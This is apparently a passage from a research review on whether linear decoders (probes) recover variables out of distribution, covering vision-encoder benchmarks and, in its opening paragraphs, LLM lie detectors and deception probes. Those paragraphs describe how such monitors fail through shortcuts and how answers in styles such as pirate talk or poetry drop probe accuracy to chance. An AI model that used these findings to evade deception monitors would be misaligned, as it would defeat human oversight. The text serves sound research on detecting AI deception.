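von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the shortcuts behind such failures. They tested eight earlier lie detectors, all linear decoders, on three sets of answers. In one set the true answer was the less likely one, in another it contradicted the beliefs of a character that the model was playing, and in the last it broke a formatting instruction. In that last set, for example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the two candidates were "(13)" and "[11]".

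Every earlier detector failed at least one of these tests. On the formatting test in Llama 3.3 70B, all but one scored below 0.4, so they mostly ranked wrong answers that followed the instructions as more truthful than right answers that didn't. The researchers then fitted a new decoder on data that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that true answers were often both unlikely and in violation of the instruction. It scored 1.000 on all three tests. Its closest predecessor, fitted on similar statements without these questions, scored 0.105 on the formatting test.

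They expected those perfect scores because they had built the fitting data to remove these correlates. A less predictable test used true and false answers from a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. The new decoder scored 0.976 on it, and the predecessor scored 0.885. The three earlier tests don't cover every correlate, however. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the older detectors was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.171 on the answers in character.

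Shortcuts are not always the main reason a decoder fails on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders fitted to the features of sparse autoencoders on data with a changed language, style or subject, where they often did worse than ordinary linear decoders. For three of the worst cases, the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance, then removed those that looked spurious. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two cases, much less than the decoders had lost on the new data. For the third, the paper reports a gain of 0.077 but concludes that the decoder needed all its features, which contradicts the gain.

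The relevant features themselves often failed to carry over. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. A new decoder for this feature alone would not help, but one fitted to the model's full activations might. The evidence against shortcuts is limited, however, because the ranking relied on automatic descriptions of the features, which were sometimes wrong. For example, one feature picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its description was about researchers and scientific authors.

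A change of writing style can disrupt a decoder just as much. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted decoders to tell honest from deceptive answers in four Gemma 3 models. On ordinary answers, every decoder had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, answered in eight styles such as pirate talk or poetry, its decoder's AUROC averaged 0.485. After Kumar added four of the styles to the fitting data, the decoder scored 0.983 on the other four.

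Kumar attributes the recovery to the more varied fitting data, but the new decoder also read layer 34 of the model instead of layer 27. The original decoder at layer 27 averaged 0.485 on those four styles, while a decoder at layer 34 fitted without the extra styles scored 0.921. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come with the change of layer, and the extra styles added only 0.062.

It is also unclear whether any of these decoders detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had instructions to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The decoders did equally well on these examples, so they may detect only that the prompt asks for a lie.

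### The order of the checks

Experimenters should remove shortcuts before they try more flexible decoders, because a flexible decoder can make even better use of a shortcut. They should also score every refitted decoder on new pictures and repeat the refit on an untrained network. With these precautions, a reasonable order is:

1. Compare correlation with R². If only R² is low, rescaling the decoder's output with a few labelled pictures may be enough.
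2. Refit the linear decoder on a mixture of familiar and new pictures in which the suspected correlates are unrelated to the variable. Keep some of the new combinations for testing. If this decoder works on both kinds of picture, the original one relied on a shortcut.
3. If it fails, repeat the refit at other layers, since the encoder may have discarded the variable on the way to the last one.
4. Fit a linear decoder on the new pictures alone. If it works there although the joint decoder failed, the variable is present but its format isn't the same everywhere. A changed encoder output, a curve or superposition could all cause this.
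5. Fit a nonlinear decoder on labels from the whole range, and plot the linear decoder's estimates against the true values. A smooth bend suggests a curve, while a sudden jump between familiar and new pictures suggests that the encoder's output has changed.
6. If many variables share the representation and few are active at once, estimate the dictionary from their known values and try sparse coding.
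7. If every decoder fails, draw pairs of pictures that differ in the variable but match in everything else, including correlates such as brightness. If the representation is the same for both pictures in every pair, the variable is missing from that layer. If it differs, the experimenters can conclude only that their decoders could not find the variable with the labels they had.

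## If a decoder succeeds out of distribution, has the variable been recovered?

A fixed decoder can keep working on unfamiliar data even if the learner has not learned the variable. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, untrained networks nearly passed such a test.

### Untrained networks that nearly pass

The simulation's designed variables are the two coordinates of a point in a square, each between −1 and 1. The generator turns them into 256 numbers, each the cosine of a random mixture of the coordinates. A small network turns these numbers into a representation, whose width the researchers varied from 4 to 1,024. They trained some networks to report the coordinates and left others at their random starting weights.

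For the out-of-distribution test, they fitted a linear decoder on points less than 0.8 from the centre, which make up about half of the square, and tested it on the points further out. The networks had trained on the whole square, so the outer points were new only to the decoder. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

| Network | R², familiar points | R², outer points | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|
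| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | 0.892 | about 0.2 |

Decoding at the outer points clearly distinguished trained from untrained networks when the networks were narrow. At greater widths the untrained networks caught up, which is consistent with the earlier result that enough random features allow almost any linear readout.

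The last column is reverse predictivity, the measure of prominence introduced at the start. It can be low even when decoding is good. Suppose a representation contains the two coordinates and eight unrelated numbers, all scaled to variance 1. Reverse R² is 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. But a decoder that ignores the eight unrelated numbers is exactly right for every point in the square, so even a perfect out-of-distribution score is weak evidence of prominence.

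Whether the wide untrained network "has" the coordinates depends on what "has" means. A single decoder reads them fairly well throughout the square, but they don't dominate the representation, and the network didn't learn them. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat transfer as necessary but not sufficient for prominence.

### The same layout in two drawing styles

The researchers used SVG-World, their benchmark with two drawing styles, to apply the test to pretrained encoders. Each picture shows four people and two animals (a dolphin and a turtle in one style, two horses in the other), so there are twelve position coordinates to decode. Their main encoder was DINOv3, and they averaged the vectors it computes for a picture's patches.

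Within a style, the decoders' estimates correlated with the true positions at 0.91 on average for the trained encoder and 0.51 for an untrained one. Across styles, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.23. The trained encoder's lead was about 0.4 in both cases, which Kutluozen and colleagues consider their strongest sign that pretraining produces directions for position that don't depend on the style. Transfer was best for the animals. A decoder fitted to track the dolphin or the turtle also tracked a horse, with an average correlation of about 0.76, while the untrained encoder's correlations for animals were around zero or below.

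Still, a correlation of 0.65 means that the estimates explain at most 42% of the variance in position.

Centring each style on its own average prevents a constant difference between styles, such as background colour, from shifting every estimate by the same amount. Such shifts don't affect correlation, so centring matters only for R².

The R² of −58.8 reported earlier came from the difference in scale that remains after centring. Let ρ be the correlation between the estimates and the true values, and let s be the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the true values. If the averages agree, then

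R² = 2ρs − s²

With ρ = 0.5 and estimates spread 8.2 times as widely as the true positions (s = 8.2), R² is about −59. For a given ρ, R² is highest when s = ρ, where it equals ρ². Rescaling the decoder's output is meant to bring s to ρ.

The rescaled scores of 0.16 and 0.31 reported earlier are for a different readout, the encoder's single summary vector. For that readout, the correlations averaged 0.38 and 0.53 in the two directions of transfer, and their squares, 0.15 and 0.28, are close to the rescaled scores. The untrained encoder scored only 0.01 and 0.02 after rescaling.

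A better fit to familiar pictures came with worse transfer. When the researchers chose the decoder's penalty by cross-validation within the familiar style, the trained encoder's R² on the patch vectors rose from 0.82 to 0.93 in that style, but its correlation in the other style fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

### Undeserved passes and how to catch them

A decoder can succeed out of distribution by using a shortcut correlate that survives the shift. In the earlier example, an encoder that keeps only brightness still appears to encode size in any drawing style where large objects remain bright. SVG-World also has such a correlate, because every person and animal moves within its own fixed lane in both styles. A decoder for the second person's position could read the position of whatever is in that person's lane, even if the encoder has not linked the position to that person.

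In SVG-Faces, an earlier benchmark from the same group, two faces with independently chosen features can appear anywhere in the picture. There R² stayed below about 0.45 for every variable, even with the pretrained encoder. (The labels depend on which face is further to the left, and this may also make them harder to read with a linear decoder.)

The control is the reversed correlation described earlier, with test pictures such as large dark objects, or people who change lanes.

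A variable may also be linear in the raw input. Suppose a generator draws a white bar (brightness 1) two pixels wide on a black row (brightness 0), starting at pixel x. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its index and adding the results gives x + (x + 1) = 2x + 1, so a linear decoder can find the position without an encoder. If another style draws the bar at half the brightness, the sum is x + 0.5. The decoder's estimates then have the wrong scale but still correlate perfectly with the position.

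Linear decoders do well on some of these datasets even with raw pixels as input. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted them to pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and reached an R² of 0.995 within a style on SVG-World, higher than with any of the pretrained encoders they tested. The R² was 0.998 on Shapes3D, but only 0.50 on dSprites and 0.64 on MPI3D.

Reverse predictivity has the same weakness, since an untrained network whose features stay close to its input can score highly without having learned anything. On Shapes3D, the variables explain 84% of the variance in the raw pixels, 67% in the features of an untrained DINOv3 and 11% in those of the pretrained one.

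The control is to run the whole test, including the shift, on the raw input and on an untrained network of the same architecture. Only the part of the score above both baselines can be attributed to training. The SVG-World pixel scores cover only familiar pictures, so they don't show how well a decoder on raw pixels would have transferred to the other style.

A trained network can also serve as its own baseline. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on texts from a designed world in which a robot moves on an 8-by-8 grid. Each text gives the robot's first grid, its last grid and the six to ten actions in between, such as "move" or "turn left". The decoder should recover the intermediate grids, which never appear in the text.

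A decoder might work out those grids by itself from information about the actions. To test this, Jin and Rinard change what the actions mean, calculate the grids that would result, and fit a second decoder for them on the same trained network. If the decoder for the true grids is more accurate, the network has contributed to that accuracy. The comparison is valid only if the altered grids are at least as easy to decode as the true ones, both when each set is decoded from a network trained on the action meanings that produced it and when the networks are swapped. They report that their model had learned to represent the true grids and that its representations generalized to new sequences of actions.

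The shift may also be too mild to matter. For their test on new combinations, Kutluozen and colleagues took the two variables with the most values, numbered the values, and withheld every pair whose numbers have an odd sum, like the dark squares of a chessboard. The horizontal and vertical neighbours of each withheld pair are therefore all in the fitting set. The table gives R² for decoders on DINOv3.

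| Dataset | Trained, familiar | Trained, held-out | Untrained, familiar | Untrained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Shapes3D | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

No held-out score differs from the familiar one by more than 0.01. On Shapes3D the untrained encoder passes as easily as the trained one.

An extrapolation split can be a harder test. On SVG-Faces, decoders fitted on a limited range of face sizes and tested outside it had an R² of 0.96 with the trained encoder and 0.20 with the untrained one. But both encoders failed on skin hue, and the untrained one did better on skin saturation.

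Experimenters can check how hard a split is by testing a decoder that should fail on it, such as one that receives only brightness or one that returns the answer for the most similar picture in the fitting set. If that decoder succeeds, the real decoder's success is little evidence that the variable has been recovered.

The shift may be mild for the encoder as well, if its training data already included the supposedly new kind of picture. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* tested this with CLIP by building large training sets that excluded the styles used in the tests. It found that examples of those styles in the usual training data explain a significant part of CLIP's performance on them. Excluding the test styles controls for this, but it requires training the encoder again.

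### When the held-out score only repeats the familiar one

Even a demanding test is redundant if its result can be predicted from the score on familiar data. The main evidence for this objection comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which evaluated more than 3,000 trained models and plotted each model's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. Both axes are stretched so that differences near 0% and 100% take up more room. On many datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line.

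For example, among 1,060 models trained on a set of small photographs and tested on a new version of that set, a linear fit to accuracy on the original set explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new one. The same kind of fit explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, and 97.5% for 39 models that estimated the pose of rendered objects under new lighting and textures. Accuracy usually dropped on the unfamiliar data, but the size of the drop could be predicted from accuracy on the familiar data.

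Camelyon17, a test of detecting tumours in tissue samples, was an exception in the same paper. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

Later work found cases where the trend reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues reported datasets on which models that scored better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. They warned that researchers who choose models by their performance on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) that noisy labels can also cause a reversal.

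A strong shortcut can produce a reversal. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates objects whose shape determines the label, while their colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A predictor trained in the ordinary way scored nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the test, while one restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. A comparison on familiar data alone would have favoured the predictor that relied on colour.

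Text classifiers show the same pattern. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that favours cues whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. In all nine experiments, the second method was less accurate on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but more accurate when the researchers reversed the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

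Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the straight-line relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is mostly a product of the tests. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that the relationship disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show it, because the shifts in those datasets don't change the shortcuts in a way that lowers the models' accuracy.

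An average over a whole test set can also hide a reversal in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another source. Across models, accuracy on images from the training source had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the new images, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of them.

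An algorithm had searched for the subset with the lowest correlation, so a low value is unsurprising in itself. But the researchers measured the correlation on models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The search also did not always succeed. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly reversed correlation contained only 6% of the images.

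These studies concern whole classifiers, but the same distinction applies to decoders on frozen encoders. In the chessboard test, the score on held-out data matched the score on familiar data, but the two differed when the style changed in SVG-World. The table uses the encoders' summary vectors as representations, and each cell gives the result for the trained encoder, then the untrained one.

| Encoder | R², same style | Correlation, other style |
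|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The familiar scores of the trained encoders are all between 0.86 and 0.93, but their correlations in the other style range from 0.26 to 0.48, in an order that the familiar scores do not predict. The untrained CLIP transfers almost as well as the trained one, and the untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than the trained one, so for these two networks the correlation across styles is no evidence that training produced the directions for position.

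The harder test thus adds information when learners with similar scores on familiar data can get different held-out scores. A change that affects every picture in the same way may not separate them. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), familiar accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on images with added noise or altered brightness, but only a weak and inconsistent predictor when the classes themselves were new. Researchers also can't easily estimate the held-out score instead of running the test, since *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data fail on datasets where the shortcut is strong.

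### How much a pass should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a pass supports recovery. It compares how often a decoder passes when the encoder has learned the variable with how often it passes when the encoder has not:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if recovered) / P(pass if not recovered)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an encoder has a 50% chance of having learned size before any test. On familiar pictures, a decoder passes for 99% of the encoders that have learned size and for 90% of those that haven't, because brightness is usually a good enough substitute for size in those pictures. A pass is therefore 1.1 times as likely if the encoder has learned size (0.99 / 0.90), so it raises the probability from 50% to 52%.

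On a well-designed held-out set, a decoder passes for only 80% of the encoders that have learned size, because the fit sometimes puts too much weight on brightness. But it passes for just 20% of the encoders that haven't. A pass is therefore four times as likely if the encoder has learned size, which raises the probability that it has from 50% to 80%.

| Test (invented numbers) | Pass if recovered | Pass if not recovered | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
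|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pictures | 0.99 | 0.90 | 52% | 9% |
| Held-out pictures | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Held-out pictures, mild shift | 0.80 | 0.75 | 52% | 44% |

If most untrained networks also pass the held-out test, as they might on the Shapes3D chessboard, the situation is more like the bottom row, and passing is no stronger evidence of recovery than passing the familiar test. The familiar test is useful mainly when a decoder fails it, which rarely happens.

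The starting odds also matter. If only 10% of such encoders learn size, a pass on the well-designed set raises the probability to 31%. A second pass on another held-out set would multiply the odds by 4 again only if the two tests could go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the same correlate survives both shifts, the second pass adds almost no evidence. Likewise, if the familiar score already predicts the held-out score, the ratio for the held-out test is close to 1 once the familiar result is known.

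In a synthetic world, experimenters could estimate these rates instead of inventing them. They could train some encoders on pictures in which size varies independently of everything else, build others that receive only brightness, and count how many of each kind pass the test.

### Does the learner use what the decoder reads?

Even when a decoder works everywhere and every baseline fails, the learner may not use the variable. To test whether it does, experimenters have to intervene by changing the activations and observing the output.

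Suppose a network sorts objects into those that fit through a hole and those that don't, and a decoder reads size from one of its layers. The experimenters show the network an object of size 3, change the activations at that layer until the decoder reads 8, and let the rest of the network run. If the network now answers "doesn't fit", as it would for a real object of size 8, that is evidence it uses size. For comparison, they should also make a change of the same length in a random direction, which ought to have less effect.

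An intervention that moves activations along a decoder's weights can inherit the decoder's mistakes. The decoder from the earlier example relied mostly on brightness, so moving the activations along its weights changes brightness more than size. The network's answer might then change only because the network uses brightness. A decoder that has passed a demanding held-out test gives a better direction to intervene along.

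The size of the change also matters. In the toy network that always answers "0", changing the internal state Z from 0 to 1 leaves the answer the same, which correctly shows that the answer doesn't depend on Z in normal operation. But the score for "1" is Z − 2 and the score for "0" is fixed at 0, so setting Z to 3 flips the answer to "1". The network never reaches that state by itself, so the flip isn't evidence that it normally uses Z.

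In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) carried out interventions in an artificial setting. They filled small boards with symbols and placed objects on them, each a fixed arrangement of symbols. They then hid some of the symbols and trained small transformers to fill them in. The transformers never received labels for the objects, but knowing which object is on a board helps predict that object's hidden symbols.

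Partway through these networks, the activations for different symbols became similar if the symbols belonged to the same object. Ferry and colleagues manipulated the activations and concluded that these shared representations play a central role in the networks' decisions. A decoder alone could not have supported that conclusion. But the networks had only three transformer blocks, and the researchers chose the task to make the internal computations easy to study.

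An intervention that works on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. Kutluozen and colleagues expect this when the variables account for little of the representation, because the parts the decoder doesn't use may affect what the network does in new situations. They haven't tested this prediction. In a designed world, experimenters could test it by making the same change to the activations on familiar and held-out combinations, then comparing the network's outputs with those it produces for real objects of the new size.
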